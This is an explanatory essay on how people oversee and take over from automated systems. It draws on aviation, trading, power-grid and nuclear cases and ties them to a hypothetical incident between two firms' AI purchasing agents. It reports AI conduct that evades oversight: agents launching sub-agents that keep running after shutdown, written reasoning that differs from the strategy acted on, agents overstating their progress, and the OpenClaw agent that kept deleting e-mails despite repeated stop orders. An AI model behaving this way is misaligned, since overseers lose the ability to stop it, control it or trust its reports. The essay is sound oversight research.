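Crews usually discover the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour rather than its displays, for example when it flies through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then, they may have little time to recover. Such mismatches occur only occasionally in service and rarely do harm, because experienced crews usually correct them. The research therefore explains how surprises arise better than it predicts how often one will end in an accident.

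Some training managers said the most important thing to learn was when to switch the automation off, but on Air France flight 447 the automation disengaged without a command from the pilots.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The times below are in UTC and come from the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. The captain left to rest at about 2:02, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed.

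| Time | Seconds since the autopilot disconnected | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | 0 | The autopilot disconnects. The co-pilot in the right seat takes the controls and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:10 | 5 | The stall warning sounds briefly, twice |
| 2:10:16 | 11 | The other co-pilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 2:10:36 | 31 | The left-hand display shows the correct speed again |
| 2:10:50 | 45 | The other co-pilot starts calling the captain |
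| 2:10:51 | 46 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps pulling up |
| 2:11:42 | 97 | The captain returns. Within seconds, the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | 132 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon starts again |
| 2:14:17 | 252 | A warning sounds that the aircraft is too close to the surface |
| 2:14:28 | 263 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

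A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. In normal conditions, the A330's computers prevent this even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. But when the computers rejected the speed readings, they switched to a different control law, the rules that turn stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. The new law didn't prevent stalls, so an input that had been safe seconds earlier could now stall the aircraft. The other co-pilot mentioned the change aloud, but BEA thinks the pilot flying may not have grasped what it meant.

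The computers had detected the sudden drop in several speed readings with a check designed to catch blocked probes. But the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and the new control law. It also displayed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could suggest that the main danger was flying too fast. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds, adding to the noise in the cockpit.

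The flight director, a pair of green crossbars that show a pilot where to point the nose, disappeared and came back several times. Before the failure, the bars had shown how to hold the cruising altitude. According to BEA's reconstruction, they later came back in a mode for climbing at 6,000 feet per minute, and then at 1,400. Neither pilot called out the change. BEA considers it likely that the bars influenced the pilot flying, who may have believed that following them would keep the aircraft level.

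The stall warning was even more misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, and the warning stopped even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying then raised the nose and the warning stopped. Anyone judging by the warning would have concluded that pulling up was working.

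### How much time the crew had

The flight lasted four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew had much less time than that to recover. BEA concludes that by about 2:12, only an extremely purposeful crew that understood the situation well could perhaps have recovered. That was less than two minutes after the first sign of trouble and about 20 seconds after the captain came back.

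The captain's return was an escalation, because the co-pilots had called the person with the most authority. He arrived within a minute, but he had missed the sequence of events, and they could tell him only that they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to ask what had happened, but there was no time. The purchasing manager in the motor order would face the same problem on opening the firm's log.

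A much simpler response could have kept the aircraft safe. In BEA's simulation of the first 49 seconds without any pilot input, the aircraft rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The speed on the right-hand display was wrong for at most 61 seconds. The other co-pilot, probably trying to give his colleague reliable information, prolonged that error by switching the display to a different set of sensors just as the original readings were about to recover.

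### Surprise, practice and teamwork

Surprise explains the first few seconds best. The BEA considers it a normal reaction for any crew and thinks it could account for the first abrupt pull on the stick. Surprise is a weaker explanation for why the pilot flying kept pulling.

Other crews had often been surprised in the same way, but this did not usually lead to disaster. BEA compared accounts of 17 events in similar conditions and found that crews struggled to analyse the situation and rarely used the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Many thought the stall warning contradicted what they knew. In a separate review of 13 events, pilots generally kept a normal cruising attitude or descended. On a TAM flight in 2003, both pilots pulled the nose up when the autopilot disconnected, but pushed it down firmly when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

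Lack of practice probably made the surprise harder to overcome. Neither co-pilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude or in handling unreliable airspeed there, so they had never built the kind of skill that Bainbridge worried operators would lose. Their simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed was set shortly after take-off and, according to some Air France pilots, produced none of the warning messages that filled the screen on flight 447. The pilot flying may also have remembered a nose-up angle of 12.5 degrees from the stall-warning procedure for take-off, which was far too steep at cruising altitude.

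The pilots also coordinated poorly, which more practice at the controls would not necessarily have fixed. The captain had implied that the pilot flying was in charge, but did not say so in front of both co-pilots, and the other co-pilot had more than twice as many flying hours. The pilot flying never said what he was trying to do, and his colleague could not easily see how he was moving the stick, which sits at the side of the seat. The colleague noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, but then went back to looking for the fault. At 2:11:37 the colleague took control, and the pilot flying took it back almost at once, without either of them announcing a proper handover.

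The recorders are better evidence of what the pilots did than of what they thought. BEA cannot say whether the pilots failed to hear the continuous stall warning or heard it and did not believe it. It says only that the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. Vibration from the stall could have encouraged that belief, because pilots' training linked such vibration to both stalls and excessive speed.

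Courts have disagreed about whether Airbus and Air France were responsible for the 2009 Rio-Paris crash. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), a lower court acquitted both companies in 2023 because it found errors but no indisputable causal link to the crash. On 21 May 2026, the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both of involuntary manslaughter. Airways reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate training. Airbus (2026) objects that the ruling contradicts the prosecutors' submissions and the investigating judges' 2019 decision to dismiss the case. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Newsday (2026).

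The conviction does not change the sequence of events that the BEA established, and the BEA does not assign legal blame. The dispute is over how much weight to give the pilots' actions and how much to give the conditions that made them likely. Woods and Sarter consider it misleading to choose between human error and too much automation, because such accidents arise from how people and machines work together.

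### When every agent works as designed

Woods and Sarter note that designers often respond to an automation surprise by saying that the system "performed as designed". Both companies in the motor order could truthfully say this.

The conditions for surprise are also stronger than in a cockpit. The agents respond to each other's messages, so they may still be acting days after the purchasing manager's last instruction. The manager may know how the firm's agent uses a number, but not how the supplier's agent interprets it. The manager also gets weak feedback, because the firm's log looks normal on its own.

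Reid and colleagues call the resulting difficulty "oversight illegibility". A person who can read every agent's log may still be unable to work out what the whole system did. Better records help when entries are missing or the decisive step is hard to find, but they help less when harm came from many individually reasonable actions, none of them decisive. Investigators can then attribute the outcome only to the agents as a group. The motor order comes close to this, because either reading of the number would have been harmless if both agents had shared it.

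Asking the agents for an explanation may not resolve the supervisor's confusion. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning can differ from the strategy it acts on, though they still consider such reasoning one of the best sources available. It may also become less useful as models do more reasoning without writing it down. In the motor order, even an accurate explanation would mislead, because each agent would describe a sensible purchase.

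### How well people diagnose failed runs

*DiLLS* (Sheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can diagnose such failures. Twelve developers examined runs in which a team of five AI agents had answered research questions incorrectly. Each developer had 20 minutes per run. For one run they read the logs in chronological order, and for another they used a tool that summarised the agents' plans, actions and individual operations.

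| Measure | Raw logs | Layered summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures each developer found | 2.25 | 3.67 |
| Failures found by only one of three developers | 50% | 17% |
| Failures found by two of three developers | 30% | 25% |
| Failures found by all three developers | 20% | 58% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.42 | 4.50 |

These shares imply that one developer found, on average, about 57% of the failures that three found between them when using raw logs, and about 80% when using summaries. A company that sends the logs to a single overseer should expect to miss problems that a second person would have seen.

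The study counted the failures that developers reported but did not check them against a known list of causes, so it measures agreement better than accuracy. The group was also small and mostly young researchers. But they had advantages that the purchasing manager would lack. They had all built multi-agent systems, and in the run they examined, one agent directed the others and a single log covered everything. They could also read the log without the problem getting worse in the meantime.

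All eight practitioners interviewed found it mentally demanding to work out what the agents had done overall. One often had to infer whether the agents had carried out their plan, because the logs did not record this. Another pointed out that a later action may make up for an earlier failure, so examining one agent alone can give the wrong impression.

Summaries can also mislead because an AI model writes them, and some include the agents' own assessments of their progress. One developer checked the details and noticed that the agents had counted a step as progress although it had yielded nothing new. An overseer in a hurry might skip that check.

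AI models can help with diagnosis, but they may mistake the place where a problem becomes visible for its cause. *AgentTrace* (2026) gave a model records of failed multi-agent runs and asked for the earliest step that caused each failure. In 47.4% of its 173 wrong answers, the model chose the step where the error appeared. The paper's own method, which traces causal links backwards, ranked the true cause first in 90% to 100% of cases, depending on the field. However, the test assumed each failure had one root cause, which is not true of every interaction crisis.

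Finding the faulty component may not be enough, because an overseer also needs to know how the fault spread to decide what to stop and what to undo. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examined 5,000 attempts by AI agents to diagnose faults in software made up of many connected services. Agents that correctly named the faulty service often could not reconstruct how the fault had spread.

### Stopping the agent that looks guilty

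Suppose the supplier in the motor order uses a separate agent to buy copper. By 18:20, that agent has bought copper for thousands of motors nobody needs. Its spending is the most alarming figure on the supplier's screens, so the supplier's manager pauses the copper agent.

Stopping the copper agent prevents further copper purchases, but the two companies' purchasing agents keep raising each other's orders. The copper agent only responds to the order book and doesn't cause new motor orders. By 18:30, the number of motors on the books has risen from about 9,700 to 18,400. If the manager then checks the copper agent, finds that it followed its instructions correctly and restarts it, the agent will buy copper for another 8,700 motors at once. Engineers at Knight Capital also made the firm's losses worse in 2012 by changing the wrong part of the system.

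To stop the loop, someone has to interrupt either the messages about motors or the orders for fans. Each message or order leads to the next, so it does not matter which agent made the original mistake. A diagram of which agents send orders to which others would show this more quickly than a search for the faulty agent. Reid and colleagues recommend showing overseers how information flows between agents in this way, but here both companies would have to contribute to the diagram.

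Pausing the right agent can also fail to stop the work if that agent has delegated it. Reid and colleagues describe agents that launch sub-agents, which keep running after someone shuts down the agent that launched them. If the firm's purchasing agent had handed the motor order to a sub-agent, the manager's screen could show the purchasing agent as stopped while the sub-agent kept sending higher totals. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown command pass automatically to every sub-agent, and that each sub-agent have a time limit in case the command never arrives.

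## How long does a person need to take over?

An overseer can stop an agent in a moment once they know which one to stop, but working that out takes most of the time. Published "takeover times" can be misleading because they measure different things. They may measure the time until a person first touches the controls, until their actions keep the system steady, or until they understand what is wrong well enough to choose the right response. A driver may brake within a second, swerve for half a minute and never learn why the car handed over control. Overseers control agents mostly by choosing what to stop, so a handover is rarely complete until they correctly understand the problem.

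### First reactions in driving

Driving has the best measurements, because carmakers need to know how much warning to give a driver who has to take over from a self-driving system. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from a takeover request, or from a critical event on the road, to the driver's first reaction, which could be braking, steering or pressing a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual groups of drivers ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

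The slowest group had received a 60-second countdown. Drivers who have more time use more of it, often to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking over. An earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite found that drivers took an average of 1.14 seconds to take over when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. A slow takeover can therefore be a careful one. In some studies, drivers who had little time reacted fast but braked or steered dangerously hard. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a systematic review, also links longer time budgets to slower but better takeovers.

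The table shows how much various conditions changed the average takeover time in experiments that compared them directly.

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 seconds |
| Looking at a hands-free screen or similar task | +0.29 seconds |
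| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
| A sound or vibration instead of only a visual signal* | −1.41 seconds |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

Most of the studies tested the same people repeatedly, and even one earlier takeover helps, so their participants were better prepared than a driver whose car hands over for the first time in months. The average times may therefore be too short for such a driver. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where a slow reaction could not hurt anyone. The averages also leave out people who never reacted at all.

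For safety, the slowest people matter more than the average. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 drivers read a newspaper or monitor the automation, then resume control when prompted, with no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. According to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), the researchers want designers to plan for this whole range. A system that allowed ten seconds would give a typical driver enough time, but some drivers would not yet have taken control when the automation stopped.

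### From touching the wheel to steering steadily

Drivers take much longer to regain stable control than to make a first reaction. In *Transition to manual*, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) switched off the automation in a driving simulator either at regular intervals or after drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. In both conditions, drivers took about 35 to 40 seconds to steady the car in its lane. That is about 13 to 15 times the average first reaction time in the meta-analysis, but the two figures come from different experiments, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

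When the automation switched off at regular, predictable intervals, drivers kept their eyes on the road more consistently, and after about the first ten seconds they also steered more steadily. Drivers who had been looking elsewhere had to locate the other cars while already steering. An overseer who has only watched the agents has the same disadvantage, for the reasons Bainbridge and later researchers gave.

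These experiments provide little evidence about how long a person needs to understand an unfamiliar fault. In a typical takeover study, the driver can see the problem through the windscreen, such as a crashed car or a missing lane marking. The purchasing manager can't see a problem in two companies' order books so directly. Aviation is a closer comparison, because pilots may have to work out from their instruments what the automation is doing.

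### What Boeing assumed about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading from either of two sensors could activate it. Pilots could counter it with switches that adjust the aircraft's trim, but if the false reading persisted, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they released the switches. To end the cycle, they had to cut off the electric trim with another pair of switches.

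*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) examines how Boeing judged this risk. Following government guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted trim movement, act immediately to counter it and follow the procedure they had memorised. The House Transportation Committee (2020) puts the assumed response time at four seconds. On these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". The rating determines how much protection the design needs, so an optimistic estimate of how fast pilots would respond led to a design with less protection.

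Boeing had evidence of slower reactions. In 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and concluded that the result could be catastrophic. The test pilot probably knew far more about MCAS than airline pilots, most of whom had never heard of it. Fortune (2020) reports that after the test, an employee asked in an internal e-mail whether the risk rating should be higher. The test pilot's finding appeared in six internal reports over several years, according to CBS News, but Boeing did not tell the regulator or the airlines. The company has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

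The simulator tests behind the hazard rating also made the pilots' task easier by leaving out the faulty sensor that would trigger MCAS in service. Boeing moved the horizontal stabiliser, the part of the tail that trims the aircraft, as MCAS would have. Pilots felt the control column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, but they did not have to deal with the other effects of the sensor fault.

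On the real flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall from the moment of take-off. Alerts also warned that the captain's speed and altitude readings disagreed with the first officer's. The crews had several apparent problems, each with its own checklist, before MCAS first moved the trim. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these simultaneous alerts would affect the pilots' response.

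Three crews faced this fault, and their responses show how reaction, control and understanding can come apart:

- On a Lion Air flight in October 2018, the crew countered several nose-down movements before noticing that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain cut off the electric trim, switched it back on, saw the problem return and cut it off again. The crew finished the flight by trimming manually.
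- On the same aircraft's next flight, a different crew countered more than 20 nose-down movements in six minutes. They reacted correctly each time, but did not cut off the trim. They failed to counter the last few movements fully, and all 189 people on board died.
- On an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the captain began to counter the first movement about 12 seconds after it started. Soon after the second, the crew discussed the cutoff switches and apparently used them. But the nose was still trimmed too far down, so they had to keep pulling. The flight data suggest that the electric trim was working again about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died.

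The second Lion Air crew reacted but did not find the remedy, while the Ethiopian crew found it but never regained stable control. No single response time could have described either failure. The NTSB observed that all three crews responded differently from one another and from Boeing's assumptions. It relied on preliminary accident reports and was criticising the certification process, not analysing the pilots' actions. Its criticism of the tests does not depend on how well the crews performed, because a test without the accompanying alerts could not have shown how long pilots would take to recognise the fault.

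The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider all the alerts a failure could produce when they assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the regulator to develop ways to test such assumptions and to require displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A company could make Boeing's mistake with AI agents by testing its overseer with a single alert when nothing else is happening. During a real incident, the same alert might arrive among customer complaints, failed payments and warnings from other agents.

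### Startle and surprise

Startle is an involuntary reaction to something sudden, such as a loud alarm, and usually passes within seconds. Surprise comes from finding that events do not fit one's expectations, and it can last much longer. The two often occur together, as they probably did when the autopilot disconnected on Air France 447.

In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies they practised regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike when the emergencies came as they did in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied greatly when the same emergencies came unexpectedly. Landman and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect with 20 airline pilots recovering from a stall in a simulator. Although the pilots had just practised the recovery, they had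 more trouble following the procedure when the stall came as a surprise.

Both experiments measured surprise more than startle, and pilots in a simulator know that something may go wrong, so the effect could be larger in real flights. The results suggest that a drill the overseer expects will overstate performance, even if they follow the procedure perfectly, because it tests whether they can carry out a response but not whether they can recognise when one is needed.

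### The half-hour rule in nuclear power

Nuclear designers typically don't count on operators to act in roughly the first 30 minutes of an accident, so the safety analysis has to show that automatic systems alone can keep the plant safe for that long. Operators may still act sooner. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, allows them to start a safety system by hand or restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly while the plant still needs it.

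The practice developed out of a debate about how far designs could depend on people. In the 1970s, some American plants needed operators to switch the emergency cooling to another water source after a pipe break, before the first tank ran empty. The American Nuclear Society's *Criteria for safety-related operator actions* set out when a safety analysis could rely on such actions. The US regulator, the NRC, considered requiring more automation. According to its *Item B-17*, the NRC's 1982 analysis used assumed rather than measured failure rates of about one in 100 actions for trained operators in the stressful early period, one in 1,000 for operators later, and one in 10,000 for automatic controls. The NRC closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, having concluded that better training, simulators and emergency procedures had dealt with the concern.

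Some measurements did support the early time limits. *Criteria for safety-related nuclear-power-plant operator actions* reports that in simulator exercises with 24 groups of operators, response times generally fell within the intervals in the draft American standard. In the IAEA's *The role of automation and humans in nuclear power plants* (1992), Boettcher explains that Britain's Sizewell B station adopted a rule of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and an hour for actions elsewhere in the plant. He also notes that in the industry's worst accidents, the safety systems worked fairly well but operators prevented them from performing their function.

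ONR acknowledges that its 30-minute rule does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they are under stress, face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. The figure is best understood as a safety margin. It would be a poor estimate of how long diagnosis takes, because that depends on the fault, the plant and the operators' training.

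Under current standards, ONR starts the 30-minute clock when the operators receive a clear indication that the plant needs protection, whereas the association of Western European regulators starts it at the initial fault. If an analysis shows that operators need more than 30 minutes to detect, diagnose and plan, the longer time applies. A shorter time can be acceptable if the signal is unambiguous, the action is simple and the person is already doing the task. ONR gives the example of a crane driver, who can make almost any fault safe by stopping the crane. In the United States, the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) sets out methods for calculating and validating the time limit for each manual action.

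Under the half-hour rule, the firm could not count on anything the purchasing manager did in the 18 minutes before the first copper order becomes final. It would have to show that the agents could do no lasting harm in that time even if no one intervened. Nuclear operators train in simulators for the accidents they may face, but the manager has never seen two agents misread each other's totals. The rule may therefore not be too strict for an order of motors, although ONR accepts that it has less value for simple facilities with few possible faults.

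### Eleven minutes for the motor order

There seems to be no good measurement of how long people take to understand an incident among AI agents. The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Sheng and colleagues, in which developers missed many failures when they had 20 minutes with the raw logs. Because the time was fixed, the experiment doesn't show how long a full diagnosis would have taken. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* proposes recording when a person reaches competent control, which would produce more useful data.

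Any estimate for the motor order is therefore an illustration. In the original version, the manager was at dinner and needed 42 minutes. This version assumes instead that the firm has a trained manager on duty with both companies' records at hand. The times in the table are invented, and the detection time includes sending the alert.

| Step | Minutes | Clock time at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 18:03:00 |
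| Noticing | 1.5 | 18:04:30 |
| Understanding | 5 | 18:09:30 |
| Deciding | 2 | 18:11:30 |
| Acting | 0.5 | 18:12:00 |
| Taking effect | 1 | 18:13:00 |
| **Total** | **11** | |

The response now takes effect seven minutes before the first copper order becomes final. The supplier's books already show about 5,100 motors, but the supplier can still cancel all the unwanted copper.

Understanding takes 5 of the 11 minutes. A louder alert that cut noticing from 90 seconds to 60 would shorten the response by less than 5%. Even if detection and noticing took no time, the firm would save only 2.5 minutes, the same as if it halved the time for understanding. A display that put the two companies' totals side by side would probably help more than any improvement to the alarm.

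The outcome also depends most on how long understanding takes, which is the estimate with the least evidence behind it. With the other steps unchanged, the manager can spend up to 12 minutes on understanding and still meet the 18-minute deadline. If understanding takes 15 minutes, as it did for the manager at dinner, the response takes 21 minutes and misses the deadline by three. Even if detection and noticing were instant, the response would take 18.5 minutes, still half a minute too long.

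ONR recommends checking for such "cliff edge" effects, where a modest delay turns a success into a failure. The average response time would hide this one. If understanding an incident took five minutes on average but more than 12 minutes in one case out of ten, the firm would miss the deadline in a tenth of incidents.

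## When has human intervention helped, and when has it come too late?

In the motor order, a few minutes determine whether a response succeeds, but some real overseers have had an hour or more and still acted too late. The four emergencies below suggest that people do best when they can stop a system, or hold it steady, before they fully understand what is wrong with it. The cases can be compared by how much time was available and whether overseers had a warning they could read, a means to stop the system, a safe state to stop it in, and a rehearsed procedure.

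### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US trading firm that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost it more than $460 million in 45 minutes. These details come from the order against the firm by the SEC, the market regulator, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

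The fault was in a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. In late July, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still had Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the setting had a different meaning on the eighth server than on the other seven. The two agents in the motor order misunderstood each other in a similar way. Once triggered, Power Peg kept trading even after it had filled a customer's order, because Knight had moved the function that counted the shares in 2005 and never retested the old code.

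The first sign came at 8:01, 89 minutes before the market opened, when an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 messages that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not review them. Nobody used them to diagnose the problem after the market opened either, even though Power Peg was the code responsible.

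At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account had a $2 million limit, but the monitor did not display limits, so only someone who already knew the figure could tell that the account had exceeded it. The monitor also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Because trades reached the account from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where they were coming from.

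Knight's staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which caused those servers to run Power Peg as well. By the time Knight stopped the orders, the router had turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. The firm had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others.

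Knight therefore had almost an hour and a half to prevent the loss and another 45 minutes to limit it. The loss averaged about $10 million for each minute of trading, so disconnecting the router after ten minutes would probably have saved most of the money. Staff could have done this without knowing what was wrong. But Knight had no procedures for such an incident, and the SEC concluded that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. Without that guidance, a technician might well hesitate to shut down a router that carried about 1% of all trading in US shares.

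The firm knew how to write such a rule, since one of its trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded a financial limit. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when a trading desk mistakenly used leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. The firm corrected the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

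### The 2003 blackout

Knight's staff received warnings but did not read them. On 14 August 2003, operators at FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio, received no alarms while their grid was failing. The failure spread into a blackout across the northeastern United States and Ontario. *August 14th Blackout*, the official report of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, reconstructed the afternoon from computer records and recorded phone calls.

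| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls |
| 14:32 | A neighbouring company, AEP, calls about a line that briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operators see no sign of it |
| 14:54 | The backup server for the alarm software fails, and the system pages FirstEnergy's computer staff |
| 15:05 | The first of three major power lines fails |
| 15:19 | AEP calls again. An operator replies that there have been no alarms, so he sees no problem |
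| 15:32 | The second major line fails |
| 15:41 | The third major line fails |
| 15:42 | An operator tells the computer staff that nothing on the screens seems to be updating |
| 15:45 | The shift supervisor tells his manager that they seem to be losing the system |
| 16:05:57 | A fourth major line disconnects, and an uncontrollable cascade begins |

The first three lines failed because they touched overgrown trees. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines, much as each generator that disconnected in Spain in 2025 worsened conditions for the others, but the cascade was slower to start in Ohio. At 15:05, just before the first of these failures, the grid could have withstood any of more than 800 events investigators later simulated. The operators then had an hour before the cascade began, and for the first 36 minutes they did not know anything was seriously wrong.

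The operators had no warning that the alarm system had failed, so they took its silence as evidence that the grid was fine. The computer staff knew the servers had failed but did not tell the operators. At 15:08, the staff restarted one server and believed they had solved the problem, without asking the control room whether alarms were coming in again. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by North America's grid reliability organisation, also faults the operators for not realising that the alarms had stopped. A test alarm every ten minutes would have made the failure much easier to notice.

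Correct warnings reached the control room by phone from AEP, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff, but they conflicted with the screens, and the operators believed the screens. One operator suggested that the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". The operators rarely told each other about these calls. One worked across the hall from the others, and each kept a separate handwritten log, so nobody saw how many odd reports were coming in.

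A second overseer gives little extra protection if both overseers can lose track of the system's condition at once. MISO, which coordinated grid reliability in the region, was the second overseer and should have caught the problem. It had a tool for predicting which lines would overload if another failed, but earlier that day an analyst had turned off the tool's automatic updates to correct an error, forgotten to turn them back on and gone to lunch. Further data problems kept the tool from working properly until 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

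The operators may have recognised the danger too late to prevent the blackout. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about an eighth of FirstEnergy's total, before 16:05:57 could have averted it. But the Task Force also said that by 15:46 even a large cut may have come too late. FirstEnergy had no system to cut demand automatically in such a situation and could disconnect few customers remotely, so a large cut would have meant sending people out to operate switches.

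The company had written instructions for dealing with overloads, which included disconnecting customers. The operators did not follow them because, for most of the afternoon, they did not know the instructions applied. They had trained on the job, mostly on normal days, and had never practised for an emergency in a simulator.

AEP's staff understood some of the danger earlier, but they had no practical way to relieve overloads in another company's area. It would have helped if FirstEnergy had disconnected customers near Cleveland. The purchasing manager in the motor order has the same difficulty with the supplier's copper.

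### Qantas 32

The pilots of Qantas flight 32 received a flood of warnings and had time to work through them. On 4 November 2010, four minutes after their Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney, part of an engine burst. Fragments tore through the left wing, damaged about 650 wires and caused a fuel leak. All 469 people on board survived without reported injuries. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), explains how the crew handled the emergency.

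The captain immediately set the autopilot to hold the aircraft's altitude and heading. The crew then considered returning to Singapore at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had ample fuel, so they asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes in a holding pattern near the airport. Completing the procedures on their screens took about 50 minutes. Because fuel was leaking, the holding pattern was safe only for a limited time, so they kept checking how much fuel was left and whether they should stay.

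The aircraft's warning system made the flood of messages easier to handle by putting the most urgent first and giving the steps for dealing with each one. On Air France 447, by contrast, the screen listed the consequences of the fault but not its cause.

The pilots still wondered whether the warning system itself was faulty, because some messages indicated trouble in a hydraulic system powered by the engines on the undamaged side. They called up other displays, discussed what they saw and decided to act on the messages. Airbus later confirmed that all the messages reflected real conditions. FirstEnergy's operators also had conflicting information, but they did not check it until much later. The Qantas crew also used judgment in applying the procedures, and decided against moving more fuel between tanks because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact.

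Before landing, the crew tested how the aircraft handled. Their first calculation of the landing distance produced no result. A second, using the aircraft's actual weight, showed that it would stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst and stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

There were five pilots in the cockpit, two of them for a training check, and together they had more than 72,000 hours of flying experience. The additional pilots made announcements, spoke with the cabin crew and helped assess the damage. The ATSB judged that the normal crew would probably have responded in a similar way without them, though they might have needed longer or dropped some less important tasks. The voice recorder kept only the last two hours, so the investigators had no recording of the crew's first discussions and relied partly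 on the crew's memories to reconstruct their reasoning.

After landing, the crew could not shut down the engine next to the one that had burst, and fuel was leaking near very hot brakes. Firefighters covered the fuel with foam, and the passengers left by stairs on the other side of the plane. The engine ran for another three hours, until firefighters drowned it with foam. Being unable to stop the engine did no harm because people could contain the danger in other ways.

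### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted e-mails while its owner was telling it to stop. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, was using the open-source agent OpenClaw to tidy her inbox. In posts reproduced by Willison (2026), she says she had told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved.

This arrangement had worked for weeks on a test inbox and had earned her trust, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was much larger and, unlike the test inbox, triggered compaction, in which an agent shortens the record of its earlier work to make room for more. Her original instruction was lost in the process.

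Yue's screenshot shows that she asked the agent at 18:00 what it was doing, then told it not to continue at 18:01, to stop at 18:02, and to stop again in capital letters at 18:03. It kept running commands to clear out old mail. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer it was running on. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that the agent stopped only when she ended all the processes on that machine. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of e-mails.

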